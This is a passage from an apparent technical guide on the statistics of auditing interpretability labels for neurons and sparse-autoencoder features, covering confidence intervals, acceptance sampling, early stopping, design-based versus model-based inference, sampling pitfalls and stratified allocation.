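| Bayesian, uniform prior | 4.9% to 9.9% | 0.01% to 0.92% |
| Hoeffding | 0.2% to 13.8% | 0% to 6.8% |

The Bayesian row uses a prior, which assumes that every error rate p from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the audit. This prior lets the auditor say that p has a 95% probability of lying in the interval.

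Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on a strict guarantee. An audit may call for that guarantee, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is about a quarter of a percentage point wider here. Brown and colleagues also show that the Wilson interval can be unreliable near zero. When p is about 0.18/n, the 95% interval contains it only about 84% of the time in large samples. For a sample of 400 labels, that rate corresponds to about 136 wrong labels in all of GPT-2 XL. If one of them turns up in the sample, the interval's lower limit is just above the true rate. Clopper-Pearson therefore seems the better choice for a published bound, while Wilson is good for a quick calculation.

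An auditor who only wants an upper limit can put the whole 5% chance of missing the true error rate on that side. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 28 errors is then about 9.5%, or 29,100 wrong labels.

### When every label in the sample is right

A clean sample is the easiest case to work out by hand. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that n random draws all miss the wrong ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher error rate would have produced a clean sample even less often. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives

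n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the labels are wrong, the auditor needs to check 299 labels and find no errors. To show that at most 0.1% are wrong, the auditor needs to check 2,995, again finding no errors.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 400 labels in the invented audit had been right, the limit would be 3/400, or 0.75%, and up to about 2,300 labels in the network could still be wrong.

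One wrong label in 299 raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To support a limit of 1%, a plan that allows one error needs 473 labels, and a plan that allows two needs 628. The auditor must choose the plan beforehand, because checking another 174 labels after finding an error is a form of selective stopping.

### Passing or failing a set of labels

Sometimes auditors only need to decide whether the labels are good enough to publish or use, and don't need an estimate of p. They can use acceptance sampling, a method from industrial inspection in which a buyer tests n parts from a shipment and accepts the shipment if at most c are defective.

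The probability that the buyer accepts a bad shipment is called the consumer's risk, because that mistake harms the buyer. The probability that the buyer rejects a good one is called the producer's risk, because that mistake harms the manufacturer. For labels, the consumer is a researcher who relies on them, and the producer is whoever ran the explainer.

To design a plan, the auditor has to choose an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, say 5% and 10% wrong labels. With n = 400, the largest c that keeps the consumer's risk below 5% is 29. The invented audit, with 28 errors, would just pass.

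A much cheaper plan gives almost the same protection against bad labels. The auditor checks 29 labels and passes the set only if all of them are right. The difference appears when the labels are good:

| True share of wrong labels | Chance of passing: no errors in 29 | Chance of passing: at most 29 errors in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 23% | 98% |
| 7% | 12% | 62% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 3.6% |

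The small plan, which checks only 29 labels, rejects a set that meets the 5% standard more than three times out of four. Most of the extra checks in the large plan are there to avoid rejecting good sets. An auditor using the small plan can trust a pass but learns little from a fail, and the people who made the labels would have reason to object to one.

Neither plan gives a reliable decision when the true rate falls between the good and bad rates. At a true rate of 7%, the large plan passes the labels 62% of the time. An auditor who needs a reliable decision there has to set the good and bad rates closer together, which requires checking more labels. Publishing the interval along with the decision also helps readers apply their own standards.

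### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking labels is slow, and it is tempting to look at the results along the way and stop once they are good enough. Suppose an auditor wants to show that fewer than 10% of the labels are wrong. Each of these rules would be valid on its own, with at most a 5% chance of passing a set in which exactly 10% are wrong:

- no errors in 29 labels
- at most 1 error in 46
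- at most 2 errors in 61
- at most 3 errors in 76

Suppose the auditor starts with the first rule and, whenever the labels fail, checks a few more and tries the next rule. A set with 10% wrong labels passes at the first attempt 4.7% of the time. The second attempt adds 2.5 percentage points, the third 1.8 and the fourth 1.3. Each calculation is correct on its own, but the set has had four chances to pass by chance, so the total is 10.3%, about twice what the auditor claims. It keeps growing if the auditor goes on.

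*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which deals with audits of search systems that may miss relevant items, allows an auditor to stop early based on the verdicts so far, provided the auditor specified the stopping rule before seeing any verdicts and has shown that it is valid. The simplest such rule splits the 5% risk among a fixed number of looks. With four looks, the auditor allows a 1.25% risk at each, so the total can't exceed 5%.

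With a confidence sequence, the auditor doesn't have to plan in advance when to check the results. The sequence gives an interval after each verdict, built so that with 95% probability all of the intervals contain p. The auditor can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and report the latest interval.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct an interval for M, the number of wrong labels, from right-or-wrong verdicts. The auditor starts with a working prior over M, such as one that treats every number from 0 to N as equally likely, and uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior after each verdict. The interval contains every value of M whose prior probability is less than 20 times its posterior probability.

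This works because the ratio of prior to posterior at the true M is a martingale, meaning that at every step its expected next value equals its present value. The ratio starts at 1 and is never negative, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The true M therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping out of the intervals. This holds even if the prior is wrong, though a poor prior makes the intervals wider. In one example, an urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls, and after 61 draws the interval is narrow enough to establish that most of the balls are green.

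Allowing the audit to stop early makes the interval wider. For 28 errors in 400 labels and a flat working prior, the final interval runs from about 3.3% to 12.5%, compared with 4.9% to 9.9% for Wilson's. Wilson's interval is the better choice for an auditor who will check 400 labels anyway. The wider interval makes sense when each verdict takes an expert an hour and the labels might turn out to be very good or very bad, since either result would allow the audit to end early.

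*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies confidence sequences to a related problem, errors in the category labels that annotators attach to data. It notes that Serfling's inequality, a classical tool for a fixed sample size, may require a prohibitive number of checks, and that its guarantee may not hold if the decision to stop depends on the results. In the paper's experiments, a method that concentrates on the labels that most affect the final score usually reached the target precision with fewer checks than other methods that allow early stopping. Because this method selects labels with unequal probabilities, the formulas given here don't apply to it directly.

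### How published studies report uncertainty

In published studies, researchers usually check only a few dozen labels, far fewer than the 385 needed for a 5-point margin when p is unknown. In its 2024 work, EleutherAI compared machine-written labels with labels that one of its researchers wrote by hand for 35 features. If someone checked 35 machine-written labels and found no errors, the upper limit on p would still be about 8%.

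Human checks in later papers are about the same size. In *C²R* (2026), a study of how to train better SAEs, three people did the scoring model's task on 30 features and matched its answers 97.3% of the time. Each made 450 predictions, but all were about the same 30 features. *From Input to Output* (2026) had two annotators judge 40 features, chosen to cover different layers and low, middle and high scores. One agreed with the system's pass-or-fail decision on 38 features and the other on 37. If the 40 features had been a simple random sample, two disagreements would be compatible with a true disagreement rate from 1.4% to 16.5%.

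The table shows the best result each sample size could give if the sample were random and every label in it were correct.

| Study | Features | Upper limit on p with no errors (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| *C²R*, human check | 30 | 9.5% |
| EleutherAI, hand-written labels | 35 | 8.2% |
| *From Input to Output*, human check | 40 | 7.2% |
| *SAEExplainer*, human check | 50 | 5.8% |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, machine scoring | 100 | 3.0% |

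In the *SAEExplainer* check, three annotators used each label to pick which of two texts activated the feature. They averaged 43.67 correct out of 50 features, where guessing would give 25. The paper reports no interval. For a single annotator and 50 features, the 95% margin would be about 9 percentage points either way.

*SAEExplainer* gives intervals for its main comparison between labelling methods, with the feature as the unit of sampling. For each held-out feature in one layer of Llama 3.1, the researchers subtracted the competing label's score from their own label's score. They then used a paired bootstrap, resampling the features with replacement 10,000 times and recording how much the average difference varied. On the input test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used, the new labels passed 68.0% of the time and Neuronpedia's default labels 49.0%, a difference of 19 points with an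 interval from 13.7 to 24.3. Against Neuronpedia's GPT-5 labels, the lead was 4.7 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.0.

Intervals like these are good evidence about which method produces better labels. They don't put an upper bound on the share of wrong labels, since one method can be clearly better than another even when both are often wrong.

With machine scoring, an auditor can score every label instead of a sample. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) labelled and scored every feature in two SAEs with 32,768 features each. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 on detection. That figure has no sampling error, but it is not the share of labels that are wrong.

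*SAE-Audit* (2026), on predicting the outcomes of clinical trials, comes closer to an audit of a dictionary. It reports the percentage of feature names that pass a verification test, alongside the percentages for random directions and neurons. For predicting whether a trial would be completed, the SAE did better than random directions by 5.1 standard errors and better than neurons by 3.4. On the harder task of predicting how many people a trial would enrol, its lead over neurons could easily be due to chance, partly because there were only 28 neurons to compare. These are again tests of a difference between methods. A search found no published audit that puts a confidence bound on the share of wrong labels in a whole dictionary.

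Some published results come close to providing the data needed for such a bound. *SAEExplainer* reports a pass rate of 68.0% on the input test for 300 held-out features, so 96 labels failed. If those features were a random sample from their layer, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of failing labels among the features eligible for that sample is 27% to 37%.

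## Must the neurons be independent and alike?

Introductory textbooks derive the binomial formulas for sample size for trials that are independent and equally likely to succeed, and the labels of GPT-2 XL's neurons seem to be neither. The neurons were trained together, and some of them respond to nearly the same text. One explainer wrote all of the labels, so if it mislabeled one neuron, it may well have mislabeled others like it. Labels are also probably worse in some layers than in others.

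The neurons need not be independent or alike when estimating the error rate p of a fixed set of labels, as long as the auditor draws the sample at random from that set. Independence and likeness matter when someone applies the result to labels outside the set or to a selected few within it. The two cases are easy to confuse because their formulas are almost the same, although the arguments behind them differ.

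### The design-based argument

In the argument that survey statisticians call design-based, the labels are fixed and only the draw is random. Let xᵢ be 1 if label i is wrong under the auditor's rule and 0 if it is right. These N values are constants, even though the auditor doesn't know most of them. Let Zᵢ be 1 if label i lands in the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The share of wrong labels in the sample is then

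p̂ = (1/n) · Σ Zᵢxᵢ

Every label has the same chance n/N of selection, so p̂ equals p on average. The textbook chapter *Design-based Inference* derives its variance from the Zᵢ alone. Because the xᵢ are constants, they come out of the variances and covariances as multipliers:

Var(p̂) = (1/n²) · [Σ xᵢ² · Var(Zᵢ) + Σ xᵢxⱼ · Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)]

The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different labels. For a simple random sample,

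Var(Zᵢ) = (n/N)(1 − n/N)

Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) = −Var(Zᵢ)/(N − 1)

The covariance is slightly negative because the sample has only n places, and a label that takes one leaves fewer for the rest.

If M labels are wrong, the first sum contains M ones. The product xᵢxⱼ is 1 only when both labels are wrong, which happens for M(M − 1) ordered pairs. The bracket therefore equals Var(Zᵢ) · M(N − M)/(N − 1). Now write S² for the variance of the fixed values, Σ(xᵢ − p)²/(N − 1), which works out as M(N − M)/(N(N − 1)). Substituting gives

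Var(p̂) = (S²/n)(1 − n/N)

This derivation involves no correlation between neurons. The variance depends on how many pairs of labels are both wrong, regardless of whether the neurons in a pair are near-duplicates or sit at opposite ends of the network. The only covariance is between places in the sample, and the auditor's random number generator determines it.

A small example shows this without algebra. Suppose there are four labels, A to D, and A and B are wrong. Of the six equally likely samples of two, one contains both errors, one contains neither, and four contain exactly one, so the variance of p̂ is 1/12, as the formula predicts. If A and B describe almost identical neurons, the six samples are the same, and so is the variance.

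Brus argues in *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, a chapter of a textbook on spatial sampling, that independence is a property of random variables and never of a population. He asks his classes whether two soil measurements taken 20 cm apart are correlated, and most students say yes. Brus replies that nobody can tell from two numbers, because correlation needs two series, which requires a random process that keeps producing new pairs. In the design-based argument, that process is the drawing of the sample. If an auditor drew a new sample of neurons a thousand times and recorded the first and second verdicts each time, the two resulting series would have almost no correlation, however much the neurons resemble one another.

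### The model-based argument

The other argument treats the labels as random. The explainer might have seen different excerpts or phrased its answer differently, so each label counts as a trial that goes wrong with some probability θ. This θ measures the explainer's tendency to make errors and is distinct from p, the share of existing labels that are wrong. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces this way of thinking back at least to Student's 1908 work, which assumed a sample from an indefinitely large population and noted that this population "need not actually exist".

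Here the two assumptions do real work. If every label has the same θ, each verdict has variance θ(1 − θ). If the verdicts are also independent, their covariances are zero, and the variance of p̂ is θ(1 − θ)/n. When they aren't independent, Brus gives the variance as

(θ(1 − θ)/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs of verdicts in the sample. Even a tiny ρ̄ matters, since it is multiplied by n − 1. With 400 labels and an average correlation of 0.01, the variance is five times as large, as if the auditor had checked only 80 independent labels.

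Likeness matters because if the labels have different chances of being wrong, the auditor's 400 estimate only the average chance among those 400. The model then gives no reason to expect the same average among the others, unless the auditor chose the 400 at random. Royall, in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, treats estimating a population mean as predicting the values outside the sample. In the invented audit, that means using 400 verdicts to predict the other 306,800, and the accuracy of the prediction depends on the model.

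When the model's assumptions hold and the sample is a tiny fraction of the population, the two arguments give practically the same margin. With 28 errors in 400, both give 2.5 percentage points. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) makes the connection precise by treating the infinite-population analysis as an approximation to the finite-population one. Because the margins are so close, people can easily quote the formula from one argument and then worry about the assumptions of the other.

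### Two networks with the same error rate

Two hypothetical networks each have 307,200 labels, of which 21,504 (7%) are wrong. In the first, the errors are scattered at random. In the second, the neurons form 100 families of 3,072 with consecutive index numbers. Every label in seven of the families is wrong, and all the other labels are right.

An auditor draws a simple random sample of 400 labels from each network. The number of wrong labels in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which depends only on N, M and n. These are the same for both networks, so the average (28), the standard deviation (5.1) and the chance of any particular count are also the same. An interval for p is therefore equally reliable for both networks.

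The networks differ when the auditor takes a shortcut or asks about θ. For the second network, suppose the explainer gets each family entirely right or entirely wrong, and θ is the chance that it gets a family wrong.

| | Scattered errors | Errors in seven families |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for p, 400 random labels | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Wrong labels among the first 400 | about 28 | 0 or 400 |
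| Margin for θ, 400 random labels | 2.5 points | 5.6 points |
| Margin for θ, all labels checked | 0.09 points | 5.0 points |

In the last row, the auditor has checked everything and knows p exactly. But the explainer has been tested on only 100 families, and a second network might have had four bad ones, or eleven. Brus found the same thing in a simulated landscape of 100 points with spatial structure. Measuring all 100 points reduced the design-based variance to zero, but the variance for the model's mean stayed at about 0.05.

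Brus can't think of an observational study in which anyone would want the model's mean. Label audits may be an exception, because a researcher choosing an explainer for the next network cares about θ. Researchers who test language models often want to estimate a similar quantity. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a test as draws from a hypothetical, infinite supply of questions. It reports that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error.

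### Should the auditor adjust for families anyway?

An auditor who samples the second network will notice that the 28 or so errors all come from the same seven families, and may want to count them as only seven errors and widen the interval. Economists usually do this with the clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within groups. Here it would give a margin of about 5.6 points.

Clustering the standard errors would be a mistake when estimating p. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) discuss almost exactly this case, in which a researcher uses the average of a random sample to estimate the average of a population that contains groups of similar units. They conclude that clustering is unnecessary and makes the interval too wide, "possibly by a wide margin". They also point out that the model-based approach would call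 for clustering with the same data.

Abadie and colleagues (2017) tested this by simulation in an earlier version of the paper, although they estimated the average effect of a treatment instead of a share. They built a population of 10 million units in 100 groups, with an effect of +1 in half the groups and −1 in the other half. They then drew 10,000 random samples, each of about 1% of the units. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average 95.0% of the time. The clustered intervals were about seven times as wide and almost always contained it.

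Had the population contained 1,000 groups, with only 100 of them drawn, the clustered intervals would have been the right ones. The sample itself can't show which situation holds, because the data could look the same in both. The auditor has to know how the sample was drawn and which labels the result is meant to cover. (Terms vary here. In *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017), "design-based" refers to chance in who receives a treatment, and the random draw of units is called "sampling-based".)

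An auditor needs to make an adjustment when drawing whole families, but not when drawing individual labels at random. That adjustment belongs in the discussion of the effects of shared structure.

### Where the assumptions come back

#### Other layers, dictionaries and models

If the auditor samples only layer 10, the labels of layer 11 are outside the sampling frame, and applying the result to them assumes that the explainer does equally well on both layers. *The potential for citizen science to produce reliable and useful information*, a paper on ecological surveys, states that a main limitation of design-based inference is that it covers only units with some chance of selection.

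Retraining an SAE raises the same problem, even on the same model and data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE were shared between training runs with different random seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group's labels were about 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect detection score as the second group's.

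The error rate might still be similar after retraining. A new dictionary will have its own mix of stable and unstable features, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable ones from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space. But expecting a similar error rate means assuming that dictionaries are alike. An auditor with 400 labels from one dictionary can't test that assumption, because the sample size for a claim about dictionaries in general is one.

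It is easy to carry labels over to a later version of a model without noticing that they no longer apply. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models for five generations, each time on text written by the previous generation, and compared them with versions trained on real text. For the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations got progressively worse relative to those for the comparison versions. Further training of the SAE largely fixed this, but information that a few features used to carry had spread over many. In the larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the effects varied by layer and by measure. An adapted SAE can keep the old index numbers, so feature 5,012 still has a label, but the label describes what the feature used to do. Gupte and colleagues didn't test labels, so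 an auditor would have to draw a new sample to find out how many go wrong in this way.

#### One label, or several

An error rate of 7% means that a label drawn at random has a 7% chance of being wrong. To apply that rate to a particular label, a reader has to assume that the label doesn't differ from the rest in any way that affects errors. But readers rarely pick labels at random. They look one up because it mentions deception, for example, or because the neuron came up in an experiment, and they usually also know its layer and score. In the second invented network, knowing the neuron's family would be enough to tell whether its label is wrong.

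Independence matters when a conclusion depends on several labels. If a researcher picks ten labels at random, the chance that all ten are right is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. If the researcher instead picks a family at random from the second network and takes ten labels from it, the chance is 93%, but in the other 7% of cases all ten are wrong. Neurons that work together on one task may well resemble each other, so the first calculation can be badly off for an explanation of how a model performs that task. The value of p alone doesn't determine which calculation is more accurate.

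#### Subgroups

Labels in one part of the network can also be wrong far more often than the overall rate. Each layer of GPT-2 XL holds about 2% of the neurons, so every label in three layers could be wrong with p at only 7%.

The sampled labels from one layer are a random sample of that layer's labels, so the auditor can compute a valid interval for the layer. But a sample of 400 contains only about eight labels per layer. If all eight are right, the upper limit on the layer's error rate at 95% confidence is 31%. Using the overall 7% as the rate for that layer assumes that the layers are alike. An auditor who needs a figure for each layer can set a sample size for each before drawing the sample, which is one use of stratified sampling.

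### How the draw goes wrong

The design-based argument depends on how the sample is drawn, so the auditor has to protect the draw. The most obvious way to spoil it is by browsing, since someone who scrolls through a website of features and stops at 400 interesting ones doesn't know how likely each label was to be chosen. A model may not do much to correct this. Brus simulated a landscape in which high values were more likely to enter the sample, then estimated the rest of the map with a standard method that is unbiased under its model. The mapped values were too high by 0.48 on average, for values centred on 10.

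Researchers sometimes have no random sample. *Readability of U.S. food handler training materials* analyses 14 guides found through a systematic search. The paper acknowledges that a design-based interpretation "is not available" and that its intervals assume the guides aren't systematically different from others of their kind. Anyone who reports an interval for labels found by browsing makes the same assumption, usually without stating it.

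Taking the first 400 indices is no better, because in GPT-2 XL these all belong to the first layer. The order of an SAE's features may be arbitrary, but some training methods are designed to put the most generally useful features first. It is safer to start at a random label among the first 768 and take every 768th label from there. Each label then has an equal chance of selection, so the estimate of p is unbiased. But neighbouring labels can never be selected together, and the variance formula no longer applies. Valliant (2025), in lecture slides on survey inference, notes that the variance cannot be estimated without bias when some pairs have no chance of being selected together. A simple random sample takes no more effort when the complete list of index numbers is on a computer.

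Filtering features before sampling can bias an audit's estimate of the error rate. Researchers often drop features that rarely fire because they are hard to label and test. In the experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their labels scored worse. A minimum firing rate would therefore probably remove many of the worst labels. Suppose a filter drops 20% of a dictionary, and 20% of the dropped labels are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. The error rate for the whole dictionary is 8%, but an audit of the remaining labels will estimate about 5%, and a larger sample will only make that wrong estimate look more precise.

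The 1936 *Literary Digest* poll is a classic example of a large but biased sample. As *Design-based Inference* recounts, the magazine mailed ballots to more than 10 million addresses from telephone books and car registrations. Over 2 million people replied, and the poll gave Alf Landon 55% of the vote for US president, but he got 37%. Many supporters of Landon's opponent, Franklin Roosevelt, had neither a telephone nor a car, and differences in people's willingness to reply probably increased the error.

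An auditor who has to filter can still calculate a worst case for the whole dictionary by counting every dropped label as wrong. If the filter removes 20% of the labels and the upper limit on the error rate for the rest is 10%, the limit for the whole dictionary is 0.8 × 10% + 20%, or 28%. Tian and colleagues removed 79% of the features from the million-feature SAEs, so this limit could never be lower than 79% there.

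When a checker replaces hard cases, the effect is like filtering the sample after it is drawn. Suppose 20 of the 372 labels marked right in the invented audit had been too confusing to judge. If the auditor keeps them and counts them first as right and then as wrong, the sample's error rate ranges from 7% to 12%, and the auditor can compute an interval at each end.

The timing of the draw matters too. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* requires, for the audit to be valid, that whatever it certifies is fixed before anyone looks at its verdicts. Labels may need to be fixed even earlier, before anyone can know which ones will be checked. If whoever runs the explainer knows which 400 labels the auditor will check, they can perfect those and leave the rest alone. The auditor would then find no errors and report an upper limit of 0.75% on the error rate, although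 about 7% of the labels were wrong. Even without a leak, anyone who knows the list, the code and the seed of the random number generator can run the draw in advance. To prevent this, the label writer can publish a fingerprint of the finished label file, and only then would the auditor take a seed from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) follows most of this advice in checking the labels that language models had given to tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. After the models had finished, the researchers drew 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which two rounds of labelling had agreed. They sampled within groups set by the original labels and published the seed. Two reviewers judged each task without seeing its label. They changed two of the 90 labels, which gives an estimated error rate of 0.85% after weighting the groups.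 Another 107 tasks, on which the rounds had disagreed, went to experts and were not eligible for the sample, so the paper describes its figure as "not a bound for the full audit".

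## How should the sample be drawn when some labels are likelier to be wrong?

A simple random sample gives a valid estimate of p however the wrong labels are spread through the network. But if the auditor knows beforehand which kinds of label tend to be wrong, drawing the sample differently can give a smaller margin of error for the same 400 checks and much more information about the worst labels.

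### Where labels tend to be worse

Label quality varies with depth in the network, but studies disagree about the direction. Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in the first few layers and roughly constant scores after that. *From Input to Output* found something close to the reverse in a sample of 50 features from each of five layers of Gemma 2 2B. It used a language model to write texts that fell just outside each label, then checked whether the feature stayed inactive on them. With first-draft labels, features stayed inactive 94% of the time in layer 0 but only 74% in layer 24. The paper also described what each feature makes the model write, and the average score of those descriptions rose with depth, from 0.23 to 0.47. An auditor therefore has to define what counts as a wrong label before deciding which layers have the worst ones.

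The differences between layers can also mostly disappear when the explainer improves. After an AI agent revised the labels, the features did not activate on 90% to 96% of the near-miss texts in every layer, and the output scores were all between 0.66 and 0.72. Grouping by layer would have helped an audit of the first drafts much more than an audit of the revised labels.

The evidence on firing frequency is mixed too. In a March 2025 Google DeepMind post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that label scores were lower for features that fire more often, at every SAE sparsity level they tried. *From What to How* (2025), a study of the image model CLIP, reports the opposite trend. It measures how similar a feature's most activating images are, without using labels, which may explain part of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between a feature's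 firing frequency and its sensitivity, but they had already removed the rarest features.

Rare features give the explainer little text to work from. In the 131,000-feature dictionary that Paulo and colleagues examined, about 15% fired at least once but no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens. Very frequent features may also be hard to label. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts many of them into types, such as features that track a token's position relative to a sentence or paragraph boundary. An explainer looking for a shared topic in the top excerpts could easily miss a pattern like that. If labels are more likely to be wrong at both ends of the frequency range, dividing features into only "rare" and "frequent" would hide this, so it is safer to use several frequency groups.

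Activation strength is a better predictor in at least one case. In the CLIP study, how strongly a feature fires on its top images had a correlation of 0.75 with how similar those images are. Strength also varies within a feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested whether people could pick out the "intruder", the one text in a handful on which the feature did not fire. They were right 65% of the time on 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lower when the other texts came from the weak end of the feature's range, but still well above chance. An auditor can group labels by the peak activation of their features, but can't put weak and strong activations of the same feature into different groups, because one label has to cover both.

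For some dictionaries, there are other clues to which labels may be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports higher average label scores for features that appear in more training runs, although many features found in only one run also score well. *DECODE* (2026) had three language models label each feature separately and scored how far they agreed. Disagreement seems a natural warning sign, since at most one of three incompatible labels can be right.

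### How the choice of band can hide a difference

Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts protein structure. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested whether stable features in Boltz-1 are easier to interpret. Stable features are those that reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random seed. They used the intruder test with a language model as the judge. Each trial had four stretches of protein on which the feature fired and one from elsewhere.

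Their first comparison found no relationship between stability and interpretability. They had matched the most stable and least stable features on firing frequency, which put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature was clearly interpretable. Interpretability therefore varied too little for stability to predict it. A broader sample did show a correlation, but part of it came from features for single amino acids, which were both stable and interpretable by construction.

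The final design sampled 150 features, 50 from each of three bins between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency. After a screen removed features unsuitable for the test, 141 remained. The judge found the intruder at least half the time for 9 of the 17 stable features and 8 of the 124 others.

Jedryszek and Crook chose this band because an earlier test had shown the effect there, and they warn readers to interpret the result with that in mind. The earlier test compared 12,204 features from 21 layers with biological annotations. Selecting the stable features multiplied the share that matched a known concept by 1.72 in the 20th to 60th percentiles of each layer and by about 1.45 in the next fifth, but did not raise it in the top fifth. Studies confined to different bands would therefore have reached different conclusions about stability.

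The same caution applies to their overall pass rate of 12%, which describes only that band. The rate also measures whether a feature has a recognisable pattern, not whether its label is right.

### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the frame into groups called strata before drawing anything, then takes a separate simple random sample from each. Every label must belong to exactly one stratum. Write Wₕ for the share of all labels in stratum h, pₕ for its error rate, and nₕ for the number of labels checked there. The estimate for the whole frame weights each stratum by its size:

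p̂ = Σ Wₕ · p̂ₕ

The samples are separate draws, so their variances add. Ignoring the small correction for a finite population,

Var(p̂) = Σ Wₕ² · pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

Suppose the auditor sorts the labels into three strata by score. The top stratum holds 60% of the labels, and 3% of those are wrong. The middle stratum holds 30%, with 10% wrong, and the bottom stratum holds 10%, with 40% wrong. The overall error rate is 0.6 × 3% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.8%.

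The simplest plan is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum its share of the checks, so 400 checks become 240, 120 and 40. To see what this gains, split the variance of a single random verdict into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ Wₕ · pₕ(1 − pₕ) + Σ Wₕ(pₕ − p)²

In this case, 0.0803 = 0.0685 + 0.0118. The second term comes from differences between strata. A simple random sample of 400 might include 30 or 50 labels from the bottom stratum, and the estimate would move down or up with that number. Proportional allocation fixes the number at 40, so the second term drops out and the variance falls by about 15%.

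Proportional allocation still spends 240 checks on the top stratum, where the verdicts are nearly all the same. Moving some of them elsewhere would help. One more check in stratum h reduces the variance by about Wₕ² · pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ². As long as this saving is larger in one stratum than in another, the auditor gains by moving a check to the first from the second. The best split is therefore the one that makes the savings equal, which happens when

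nₕ is proportional to Wₕ · √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

This is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. Here the three products are 0.102, 0.090 and 0.049, so the 400 checks split into about 170, 149 and 81. The variance is about 27% lower than for a simple random sample of 400. A simple random sample would need about 551 checks to match it.

| Plan for 400 checks | Top, middle, bottom | Margin for p | Margin in the bottom stratum |
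|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 240, 120, 40 | 2.8 points | about 15 points |
| Proportional | 240, 120, 40 | 2.6 points | 15 points |
| Neyman | 170, 149, 81 | 2.4 points | 11 points |
| Equal | 133, 133, 134 | 2.5 points | 8 points |

The margin for p hardly changes from one plan to the next, but the margin for the bottom stratum changes more. With a simple random sample, the auditor could say only that between about 25% and 55% of the labels in that stratum are wrong. An equal split nearly halves that margin, and in this case it also gives a better overall estimate than proportional allocation. An auditor who expects readers to care about the worst labels might well prefer the equal split to Neyman's plan.

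When strata are sampled at different rates, the error estimate has to be weighted. Suppose the Neyman sample contains 5 wrong labels in the top stratum, 15 in the middle and 32 at the bottom. The raw error rate is 52 out of 400, or 13%, but the bottom stratum makes up a fifth of the sample and only a tenth of the dictionary. Weighting each stratum by its share of the dictionary gives an estimate of 8.7%. Anyone who publishes the raw verdicts should include each label's stratum, because readers can't compute the weighted estimate without it.

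Neyman allocation depends on error rates that the auditor doesn't know yet, but rough guesses are good enough. If the auditor had guessed 5%, 10% and 20% for the three strata, the split would be about 201, 138 and 61, and the variance would still fall by 25%. But an auditor who got the order backwards, expecting 40% of the labels in the top stratum and 3% in the bottom one to be wrong, would check only about 17 labels at the bottom, and the variance would be a third higher than with a simple random sample. Even then the estimate would be unbiased, because the weights come from the known sizes of the strata. Since findings about layers and frequency differ so much between studies, it makes sense to check a few dozen labels per stratum first, or to use proportional allocation, which needs no guesses.

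An auditor who has already drawn a simple random sample can still sort its labels into strata and apply the weights, a method called post-stratification. In the invented case, this would reduce the variance by about 14%, nearly as much as proportional allocation, but it can't add labels to a stratum that happened to receive few.

Like the textbook interval, the variance formula fails when a sample contains no wrong labels, and stratifying makes this more likely to happen in at least one stratum. If all 170 labels sampled from the top stratum are right, up to 1.8% of that stratum could still be wrong, which would add about 1.1 percentage points to p. An auditor who needs a strict upper limit can calculate an exact limit for each stratum, allowing a third of the 5% risk in each, and then take the weighted sum. The result is valid but higher than necessary.

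### When some labels matter more than others

So far every label has counted equally. That makes sense for judging an explainer, but someone who uses the labels to read a model's activations will see the frequent features repeatedly and may never see the rare ones.

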